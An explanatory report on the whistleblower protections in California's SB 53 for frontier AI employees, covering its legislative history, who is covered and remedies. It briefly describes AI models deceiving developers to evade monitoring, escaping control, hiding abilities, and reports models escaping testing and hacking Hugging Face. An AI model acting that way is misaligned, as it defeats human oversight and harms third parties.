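# California's SB 53 Whistleblower Protections for Frontier AI Employees

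## What kept AI employees from speaking, and how did that lead to the law?

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is a California law about the most powerful artificial intelligence models and the people who work on them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The act has two main parts. One is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (the Transparency Act), which requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The other adds sections 1107 to 1107.2 to the state's Labor Code. These sections protect certain employees from retaliation when they report such risks or violations of the Transparency Act.

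The ban on retaliation applies to every "frontier developer", but only large ones must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

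### Dangerous but legal

California already had a general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It forbids employers in every industry to retaliate against employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law, and it forbids company rules that prevent such reports. This protection depends on the employee suspecting that a law has been broken. An engineer who sees a leaking tank at a chemical plant can usually point to a regulation, but an engineer at an AI company who came to believe in 2024 that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon would have struggled to find one.

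SB 53's three sponsors were Encode (a youth-led AI policy organisation), Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. They based their case on this difference. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, reprints part of their coalition letter. The sponsors argued that in older industries a safety hazard probably breaks some existing law, so the law already protects whoever discloses it. They said that AI, by contrast, was nearly unregulated, and that "dangerous behavior at AI companies might not today be illegal".

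The same letter also described a contractual obstacle. AI companies commonly had staff sign broad non-disclosure agreements and non-disparagement agreements (promises not to criticise the company). The sponsors wrote that these often restricted nearly every disclosure that the law did not expressly protect. The two obstacles made each other worse, because a broad enough contract can forbid a report about a lawful but dangerous project if no statute protects that report. An employee who speaks anyway risks a lawsuit as well as the job.

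### OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 letters

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, required departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company. They were also forbidden to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

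William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI's safety staff in February 2024, described the terms to a US Senate hearing that September. He told senators that anyone who declined to sign would "lose all the equity" they had in the company, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet that investigated SB 53. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, told the same hearing that when a person considers disclosure, "it's you and you alone" against a rich company and its lawyers.

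Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which left him free to discuss why he had gone. He later put the equity at stake at about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and The New York Times valued it at roughly $1.7 million. After the Vox report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause allowing it to do so. OpenAI then released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms. It had largely dropped the industry's best-known restriction on speech by choice, under bad publicity, before any legislature acted, but no AI law stopped another company from writing a similar one.

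On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections concern illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. SB 53's sponsors would later make a similar argument.

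They made four demands of AI companies, not lawmakers. The first was that companies neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, nor punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. The second was a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. The third was support for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also raise concerns with the public as long as they protected trade secrets. The fourth was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

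Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, a safety bill with much heavier requirements than SB 53. OpenAI opposed it, and in August 2024 Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote to Newsom and legislative leaders to criticise the company's opposition. On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published a letter urging the governor to sign the bill.

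### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Whistleblower terms were a small part of SB 1047. The bill would also have required safety protocols before training, the ability to shut a model down, and outside audits, with penalties of up to 30 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), employees could have reported noncompliance to the state's Labor Commissioner or to the Attorney General. The bill would have closed most of the gap in section 1102.5 by covering reports that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even where the employer had broken no law, and by extending protection to some contractors and advisers.

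Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed its successor, SB 53. He objected to the bill's regulatory design, writing that by aiming only at the largest and most expensive models, it "could give the public a false sense of security". He did not object to its whistleblower protections. He then convened experts to advise on frontier models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

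Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 as a bare statement of intent, without waiting for the experts. On 27 February he added two parts of SB 1047, a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute and the whistleblower chapter. The whistleblower provisions are therefore older than the Transparency Act, which now comes before them in the text. One clause in the February version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) still referred to "covered models and covered model derivatives", terms from SB 1047 that the new bill did not define. The Senate Judiciary Committee had received no timely opposition by its hearing in April, and the full Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to none.

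The experts published their report in June 2025. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that existing whistleblower protections in many sectors focus on violations of law, but a company that released a model without following its own safety policy might clearly create a risk without breaking any law. It says policymakers "may consider protections that cover a broader range of activities" and might borrow good-faith reporting from cybersecurity. The San Francisco Public Press says the panel recommended protection for all employees, contractors and third parties. The passage that legislators relied on is more tentative, and deals more with what is reported than with who reports it.

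Over the summer, Wiener added the transparency duties that became the Transparency Act. He also widened the bill's whistleblower chapter to cover false statements in a developer's published safety documents, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis of the 2 September version, still described protections for "employees and contractors".

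### The amendments of September 2025

Three days later, on 5 September, amendments removed contractors from the bill and introduced the "covered employee", a category limited to staff with responsibility for certain safety risks. The table compares the February 2025 wording with the wording Newsom signed.

| | February 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | "a person who performs services for wages or a salary", including some "contractors or subcontractors and unpaid advisors", and "corporate officers" | "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" |
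| Danger they may report | activities that "pose a critical risk" | activities that pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk |
| Size of the possible harm to people | death or serious injury of "more than 100 people" | "more than 50 people" |
| Misconduct they may report | "false or misleading statements about its management of critical risk" | any violation of the Transparency Act |
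| What may not silence them | "a rule, regulation, or policy" | "a rule, regulation, policy, or contract" |
| Who must run an anonymous channel | "a developer" | "a large frontier developer" |

The first row holds the change that caused the dispute. In February the words "assessing, managing, or addressing" limited only the outsiders: a contractor or unpaid adviser had to do risk work to qualify, and an ordinary employee did not. The final text drops the outsiders and applies their limit to the employees. (Press accounts in which any contractor or board member once qualified overstate the earlier draft. It did not mention board members, and it defined "contractor", oddly, as a firm and its managers.)

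Other changes broadened the protections. The final law halves the number of casualties required by the definition, covers contracts as well as policies, and protects reports of any breach of the Transparency Act. The lower casualty figure and the word "contract" were already in the bill on 2 September, so the last round of amendments kept these gains but reduced the number of people who could use them.

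Among the people excluded from the new protections, contractors lost the most. The Assembly committee pointed out that the new sections do not protect third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Employees outside the covered group keep the protection of section 1102.5, and SB 53 expressly preserves their right to use it to report violations of the Transparency Act. That act requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own published safety framework, so the experts' example of a company that ignores its safety policy can now be a violation of law, which any employee may report. But for dangers that no framework foresaw, the gap that the sponsors described in April 2025 remains for most of the workforce.

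### The dispute over the narrowing

Two early supporters told the San Francisco Public Press that they regretted the change. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning" for an industry with so little regulation. In her view, the widest definition of a whistleblower always best protects both the people who speak and the people the technology affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local transparency group, had wanted "fairly broad and fairly standard" provisions, and said legislators had instead "winnowed down" the protection to certain people in certain parts of a company. Both organisations were still on the committee's list of supporters for the 11 September hearing, though the committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to revise their positions.

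The law's text supports their complaint about who qualifies, and so does a comparison with other industries. The Public Press found that federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways protect contractors as well as employees. It also found that these laws protect reports of hazards even when no one has broken a law, which Wiener had presented as new in SB 53.

An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof, so Rosenberg's other objection, that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove a coming catastrophe, goes too far. The newspaper makes a similar mistake by treating the law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm that has already happened, as the list of what employees may report. In the Labor Code sections, that list only helps define who is a covered employee.

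Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, defended the compromise. He told the Public Press that if too many people could claim protection, the number who might use it unfairly against the companies "goes really high". AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the exposure of proprietary information and the harm to their reputations, and Encode took those worries seriously. The trade-secret concern looks weaker given the act's limits on disclosure. The act protects reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company, but not to the press, and it exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. Officials may share reports with other parts of government, but must "strongly consider" trade secrets when they do. Gandhi's worry about unfair use is more convincing, since every additional protected person is a possible plaintiff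 and a retaliation lawsuit is normally public.

Industry groups still objected after the bill stopped covering contractors. Writing jointly after the 5 September amendments, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet said SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law "for just one industry". They argued that existing protections are deliberately tied to illegal acts so that everyone knows where the line is. The bill's sponsors had complained about that same limit, which doesn't help an employee who sees a danger that breaks no law. The laws the groups cited as examples don't fill this gap. Labor Code section 6310 concerns unsafe working conditions, and the main whistleblower section of the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act concerns corporate fraud.

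They argued more persuasively that researchers experimenting with new systems can disagree in good faith about what counts as a risk, and that phrases such as "specific and substantial danger" leave room for that disagreement. The Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, had made a related objection to an earlier draft, saying its definition of catastrophic risk was open to "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators".

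Nobody has said publicly who asked to remove contractors from the bill's protections or to limit which employees it covers. The Assembly committee wrote that the bill had narrowed in several ways "to address opposition concerns", but it did not attribute any change to a particular opponent, and the industry letters it reprinted contain no request for either change. At the 11 September hearing, Wiener said he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode also described negotiations with the governor's office and stakeholders.

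When the Public Press pressed further, Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. His staff did acknowledge talks with TechNet before the vote and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which later endorsed the bill. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions. It released no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption. Gandhi's remark about company pressure comes closest to a first-hand account, but he named no company. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate agreed by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

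### The four demands and the enacted law

The "Right to Warn" signatories had asked for commitments from companies, and SB 53 turned some of what they wanted into legal duties:

1. No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no loss of equity for it: met in part, since contracts may not block a covered employee's protected reports, but the new sections do not ban non-disparagement agreements as such and contain no rule about companies taking back vested equity.
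2. An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body: met in part, through an internal channel at large frontier developers whose reports reach directors, with no independent body.
3. Freedom to raise concerns openly, including with the public: not met, because the new sections protect reports only to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company.
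4. No retaliation against those who go public after other routes fail: not met, because the new sections do not protect disclosure to the press or the public at any stage.

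## Who is protected, for reporting what, and to whom?

Sections 1107 and 1107.1 protect a worker from retaliation only if (1) the employer is a frontier developer, (2) the worker is a covered employee, (3) the report concerns a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Transparency Act, (4) the worker has reasonable cause to believe what they reported, and (5) the report went to someone on the statute's list. An employee who isn't covered can still rely on the older section 1102.5, but only for reports of lawbreaking.

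### Employers above the threshold

The computing threshold applies from the start of training, so a company can be covered before its first very large model is finished. SB 53 creates no public register of frontier developers, so outsiders have to estimate which companies qualify. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above the threshold. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI also met the revenue test.

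That count is out of date. The Transparency Act requires only large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, so a company that publishes one under the act comes close to admitting that it meets both thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) states that it is such a framework. Anthropic published its own in December 2025 and referred to "frontier AI developers like ourselves". xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) declares compliance with the act.

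Google DeepMind and Meta probably belong with these three. Nobody doubts their revenue, and both had published or updated frameworks by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But a framework alone does not prove that a company has crossed California's threshold, because the European Union's AI rules also call for safety documents, and their default threshold is a tenth of California's. The evidence for Microsoft is weaker. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* includes it among five to eight covered companies, but wrongly treats the threshold as beyond any existing model.

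If the employer qualifies, an employee can report danger from any of its foundation models, including small ones. The Transparency Act defines catastrophic risk in terms of a "frontier model", but the Labor Code's definition uses the wider term "foundation model". An evaluator at OpenAI can therefore report a dangerous model that took far less than 10^26 operations to train. The new sections do not protect evaluators at a start-up that has only ever trained small models, however dangerous those models are. The California Legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that such companies may one day need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier developer. Because the Labor Code borrows those definitions, any change legislators make to them would also affect who has whistleblower protection.

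### Covered employees

A covered employee is one responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, of which the Labor Code lists four:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this results in death, injury or damage to property.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
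3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

This list describes the employee's job and does not limit what the employee may report. A security engineer who guards model weights is covered even if nobody has stolen them. Sophie Luskin, a Princeton researcher, overlooks this in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) when she objects that concerns "should not need to result in these dramatic occurrences" to deserve protection. She also omits the fourth incident, the only one that can happen before anyone is hurt.

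Her complaint that the category is narrow is stronger, though nobody yet knows how narrow it is. The Institute for Law & AI describes two readings. The wide one covers anyone with some responsibility for information security, which could be a large share of a company's staff. The narrow one covers only the safety team, or only those of its members who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute thinks the wording probably covers most people whose work relates to AI safety, and that a court may have to decide.

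Some of the text supports the wide reading. In the Transparency Act's list of critical safety incidents, a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The Labor Code's version adds damage to property, which brings in more of the people who protect a company's systems. The act also directs courts to interpret it liberally, in line with its purposes. But legislators added the words about responsibility in September 2025 to limit which employees qualified, as a company's lawyers would surely point out. Until a court rules, employees have to guess which reading will win before they speak, and their employer writes the job descriptions that may affect whether they qualify.

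Some limit of this kind is defensible because, as the institute notes, people who work on these risks are best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. But that argument does not justify excluding contractors, whom AI companies often hire for this work, including red-teaming and safety evaluations. Section 1102.5 does not cover contractors either, so SB 53 did not change their protections. The institute suggests that a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee.

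Two other limits have attracted less attention. According to the institute, California's Labor Code governs only people whose employment contract is under California law, which leaves out many staff in foreign offices. The new sections also contain no rule about former employees. A company may not enforce a contract that prevents "a covered employee" from making a protected report, but it is unclear whether someone who has resigned still counts as one. This could matter a great deal for the kind of exit agreement that OpenAI once used.

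### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The first subject that a covered employee may report is a catastrophic risk. Under section 1107, this is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a foundation model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. "Work" here means developing, storing, using or deploying the model. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

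- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item excludes attacks under human supervision. If a criminal directs a model to attack a power grid, the risk falls outside the definition no matter how many people the attack might kill. The single-incident rule excludes other dangers. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times, which might not qualify because no one incident would kill more than 50 people.

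Section 1107 also excludes risk from information that anyone could get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, and lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin criticises the last exclusion, pointing out that the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still injured people. The San Francisco Public Press says it would leave employees unprotected if a federal agency accidentally killed people with an out-of-control system, though that depends on whether a court would call such an accident "lawful activity". The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so the terms of a military contract could matter too.

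Section 1107.2 adds that, for the purposes of the definitions, a loss in the value of equity is not damage to or loss of property. Suppose an evaluator fears that a model acting alone could attack a bank, causing $400 million in theft and repairs and reducing the bank's market value by $3 billion. Only the $400 million counts towards the $1 billion threshold, so the property test is not met. The Public Press misread the section as saying that a fall in the share price is not a loss "the whistleblower could sue to recover", but the section does not concern an employee's own shares.

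To be protected for reporting a catastrophic risk, an employee must have reason to believe that the company's activities "pose a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of that risk. A model that could steal $2 billion without supervision presents a catastrophic risk, but a company could argue that reporting it isn't protected because the theft would endanger nobody's health or safety.

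The words "pose" and "risk" in section 1107.1(a)(1) also mean that the law covers reports of a danger that exists now, even if nobody has been hurt. This contradicts the Public Press's main criticism, that protection mostly begins only after harm. The newspaper's table comparing SB 53 with other laws marks employees who report before harm occurs as "not protected". When a reporter asked Wiener in November 2025 whether the law protected reports made before harm, he answered correctly, though he sounded unsure: "I think it would be before or after." The newspaper's criticism fits only one kind of report, the complaint that a company failed to tell the state about a critical safety incident. For that complaint, an incident must already have happened, and three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm.

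### The threshold and what an employee must believe

Critics have a stronger case when they say that the threshold is too high. The Institute for Law & AI calls it unprecedented and notes that New York's whistleblower law can cover significant harm to a single person. The Public Press found that California's own health-care law protects workers who report unsafe conditions even if those conditions are legal. The institute adds that a risk of 49 deaths appears to be too small to report. That is slightly too strict, because serious injuries also count, so a risk of 49 deaths and two serious injuries would be enough. The threshold is strangest for the covered employees, whose job may be to prevent a loss of control that could kill one person, but who cannot use this part of the law to report that danger unless it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

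The problem arose in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed the act, then asked the state to strengthen it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered the hack and that Wiener called this a mistake. Section 1107 lists both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, so the episode probably fell outside the definition because the harm was too small. An employee who had foreseen the hack would have faced the same threshold.

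The standard of belief softens this a little, since an employee whose reasonable belief turns out to be mistaken keeps the protection. Luskin writes that whistleblowers would have to show a risk that is foreseeable, material and "more than a good faith belief", and calls this a departure from standard whistleblower law. But "reasonable cause to believe" is also the test in section 1102.5, and the Institute for Law & AI regards it as friendly to whistleblowers. (Good faith alone is enough to use the internal channel that large developers must provide, though not to win protection from retaliation.)

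The belief must still extend to the size of the harm, which is hard to judge. An engineer may have excellent grounds to think that a model is dangerous but no way to tell whether the worst case is 20 casualties or 2,000. The institute worries that this requirement will deter people from reporting. That concern seems justified, since an employee who gets the estimate badly wrong may have no case.

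### Who may receive the report

A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. They do not have to report inside the company first.

The rest of the act clearly indicates that "Attorney General" means California's, though Luskin finds it unclear whether the term refers to the state or US official. Section 1107.1(c) lets covered employees use the state Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and the act requires the Attorney General to send the Legislature an annual summary of their reports, beginning in 2027. The question hardly matters, since the act also protects reports to federal authorities, which include the US Attorney General.

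The Attorney General must keep a hotline caller's identity and information confidential during the initial review, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of section 1102.7. This temporary protection partly answers the Institute for Law & AI's criticism that the external channels have no confidentiality requirement.

SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and both Luskin and the institute doubt that the term includes members of Congress. The term is broad, and the instruction to interpret the act liberally favours including them. But Luskin points out that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act expressly names members of Congress, and California's drafters could have done the same. A cautious employee would also send the report to a federal agency or the Attorney General. If the report concerns a violation of law, section 1102.5 separately protects testimony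 before "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry".

The list of recipients does not include the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. Section 1107.1 therefore does not protect a covered employee who warns that office about a danger that breaks no law, even though the office may know more about AI incidents than any other part of the state government.

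### Violations that any employee may report

The second subject in section 1107.1(a) is a violation of the Transparency Act, which has no casualty threshold. It also doesn't matter whether the person reporting it is a covered employee, because other employees can rely on section 1102.5. That section protects them if they report the violation to any government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. Section 1107.1(j) also preserves their right to report violations of the whistleblower chapter. For example, a software engineer could report that the company had punished a colleague on the safety team for speaking up.

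The Transparency Act imposes several duties whose violation an employee could report. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and publish a basic transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. A large frontier developer must also follow its own published framework and must not mislead the public about whether it does.

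This last duty can make dangerous but otherwise lawful conduct a reportable violation. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. An OpenAI accountant who saw good evidence that the company had deployed such a model without enough safeguards could report it without being on the safety team or estimating casualties.

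How often this helps depends on how precisely companies write their frameworks. OpenAI's framework leaves it to a "holistic judgment" whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. Showing that a holistic judgment broke the rules would be much harder for an employee than spotting a missed deadline, which is easy. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less may not have a framework.

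Legal guides can blur the difference between the two subjects. *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), from the California legal publisher CEB, lists "disclosing internal safety failures" and concerns about inadequate security protocols among the protected topics, but neither is protected in its own right. A report of weak security is protected only if the weakness creates the required catastrophic danger or breaks a law, for example by departing from the security practices in the company's framework.

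### Four cases

Suppose a safety evaluator at a large frontier developer finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The company has broken no law and has followed its framework, which did not address this ability. She calls the Attorney General's hotline. Section 1107.1 protects her because her job makes her a covered employee, her test results give her reasonable cause to believe that many people could die, and the Attorney General is a permitted recipient. Before 2026, section 1102.5 would not have protected her. The company's best reply would be that the same instructions were already available in textbooks, which would take the risk outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Even if that were true, she would still be protected if she had reasonable grounds to believe otherwise.

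A marketing employee at the same company hears about the results and calls the same hotline. She has no responsibility for safety incidents, so she is not a covered employee, and the danger breaks no law, so section 1102.5 does not protect her. The company could dismiss her for the call without violating either section. But if her manager asks her to write that the model poses no biological risk, and she has good reason to think the company knows this is false, section 1102.5 protects her if she reports it as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Marketing staff may be among the first to see such statements.

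An outside contractor hired to test the company's models finds the same problem as the evaluator. He may understand the danger better than the company's own staff, but neither section protects him unless a court decides that he is an employee. If a critical safety incident has already happened, he can report it to the Office of Emergency Services through SB 53's public reporting channel, but SB 53 does not stop the company from ending his contract for doing so.

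Finally, the evaluator takes her results to a journalist. She meets every condition except the last, because the press is not a permitted recipient. The law has no provision for warning the public, although Luskin describes it as protecting covered employees "who warn the public". The Institute for Law & AI notes that there is no explicit exception even for an imminent danger. If she had called the Attorney General first, the company still could not punish her for that call, but it could try to punish her for the interview. If she then showed that the call had contributed to her dismissal, the company would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to the call.

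## What must developers do, and what can an employee win after retaliation?

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not stop its covered employees from making protected reports and must tell them about their rights, whatever its revenue. Only a large frontier developer must also run an anonymous reporting channel. Legal guides sometimes get these duties wrong. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) presents the channel as a requirement for employers generally, and CEB lists employee training among the duties of large developers, although the statute does not require it.

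### Contracts and notices

Section 1107.1(a) forbids a developer to make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic danger or a Transparency Act violation. On its wording, a developer cannot use even an agreement from before 2026 to block such a report. Subdivision (b) forbids a developer to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting any other lawbreaking, such as fraud. Section 1102.5 already bars a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents those reports, but it does not mention contracts. Subdivision (b) omits the word "enforce", so it may not help someone whose older agreement blocks a report of fraud.

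A developer can give notice of rights in two ways. It can keep a notice posted in every workplace, give new covered employees an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to those who work remotely. Or it can write to each covered employee at least once a year and make sure each one receives and acknowledges the letter. A company that sends letters has to decide who its covered employees are, whereas a posted notice doesn't identify anyone. Anyone who received a letter could later show it to a court as evidence that the company regarded them as covered.

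### The anonymous channel

The channel that a large frontier developer must provide works in four steps:

1. A covered employee who believes in good faith that the company is creating a catastrophic danger, or has violated the Transparency Act, reports it without giving a name.
2. The company sends that person a monthly update on its investigation and on what it has done in response. Since the reporter is anonymous, the system has to carry messages in both directions.
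3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
4. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share does not apply to that person. The text does not expressly forbid the company to tell them anyway.

The statute sets no deadline for an investigation and does not say when the monthly updates may stop. It requires only that the process be "reasonable", which the Institute for Law & AI thinks is too vague. A company could assign the process to its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or to an executive whom a report might accuse. SB 53 does not require a confidentiality policy for the channel, and it does not explicitly stop a company from trying to work out who sent a report. The sender may be easy to identify if only a small safety team can use the channel.

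An employee can use the channel properly and still have no protection from retaliation, because the channel requires only good faith, while protection requires reasonable cause. Suppose an engineer sincerely suspects that a model is hiding its abilities but has only a hunch. If the company identifies and dismisses him, he has no claim under section 1107.1, as the institute points out.

The list of recipients creates another possible gap. An employee reporting a danger that breaks no law must tell someone with authority over them or "another covered employee" with authority to investigate. If an outside firm or a general compliance officer receives the anonymous reports, a company could argue that neither is a listed recipient. A court would probably reject that argument because it would make the required channel unsafe to use, but the drafters could have prevented it by adding the channel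 to the list.

These gaps matter because many whistleblowers report inside the company first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports people in AI companies who want to raise concerns. Its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Employees had reported internally first in 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the SEC documented, and whistleblowers had done so in 75 per cent of its successful cases in 2021. Because internal reporting was also common in the successful cases, the 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence against internal channels than it seems on its own.

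### A dismissal three weeks after a report

Suppose a safety evaluator tells her manager on 2 March that a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The company dismisses her on 23 March and says it is restructuring her team.

An employee who faces retaliation can ask a superior court for a temporary injunction, such as an order to give her job back while the case continues. The court must consider the harm to her and the "chilling effect" on other covered employees. It must grant appropriate relief if she shows reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, a much lower standard than she must meet to win the case. The order can last until a court or agency decides the claim, and an appeal does not suspend it. The company may still discipline or dismiss her for conduct unrelated to the claim.

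At trial, she must first prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. It need not be the main reason. Three weeks is suspiciously short, but she would also want evidence such as an email in which her manager complains about the report. The company plainly knew what she had said. An employee who reported anonymously would first have to show that the company had found out or guessed who they were, so anonymity protects reporters but also makes retaliation harder to prove.

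The burden then moves to the company, which must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A redundancy list that named her in February would be a good defence, but one that first named her on 10 March would be much weaker. Section 1102.6 sets almost the same test for claims under section 1102.5, and Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) notes that the California Supreme Court confirmed its use in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* in 2022. Rulings on the older section should therefore help courts apply the new one.

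If an employee wins, the court may order the company to pay her reasonable attorney's fees. The section does not let a winning company recover its fees from her. It does not list damages, but it preserves remedies under other state laws, and the Institute for Law & AI expects a successful whistleblower to receive them. Unlike the federal bills, it does not offer double back pay or restrict private arbitration.

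An employee could try a state agency instead of a court, but it is unclear whether that route is available. Section 1107.1 mentions an "administrative proceeding", but the June 2026 version of the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, which lists the laws that the state's Labor Commissioner enforces, includes section 1102.5 and not section 1107.1. An employee who wants to use this route should also complain under section 1102.5 where possible, normally within one year of the retaliation.

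### The $10,000 penalty and the 90-day presumption

Two other California rules help some whistleblowers: a civil penalty of up to $10,000, paid to the employee, and a presumption of retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days of the protected activity. Neither clearly applies to the evaluator, because the danger she reported did not involve a violation of law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) contains both the penalty and the presumption. The penalty in section 1102.5 is for a violation of "this section", so a claim that rests only on section 1107.1 does not qualify. The presumption is in section 98.6, a general ban on retaliation, and in the state's equal-pay law, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* also explains; section 1102.5 does not include it. Section 98.6 also has its own $10,000 penalty, so its scope matters for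 both rules.

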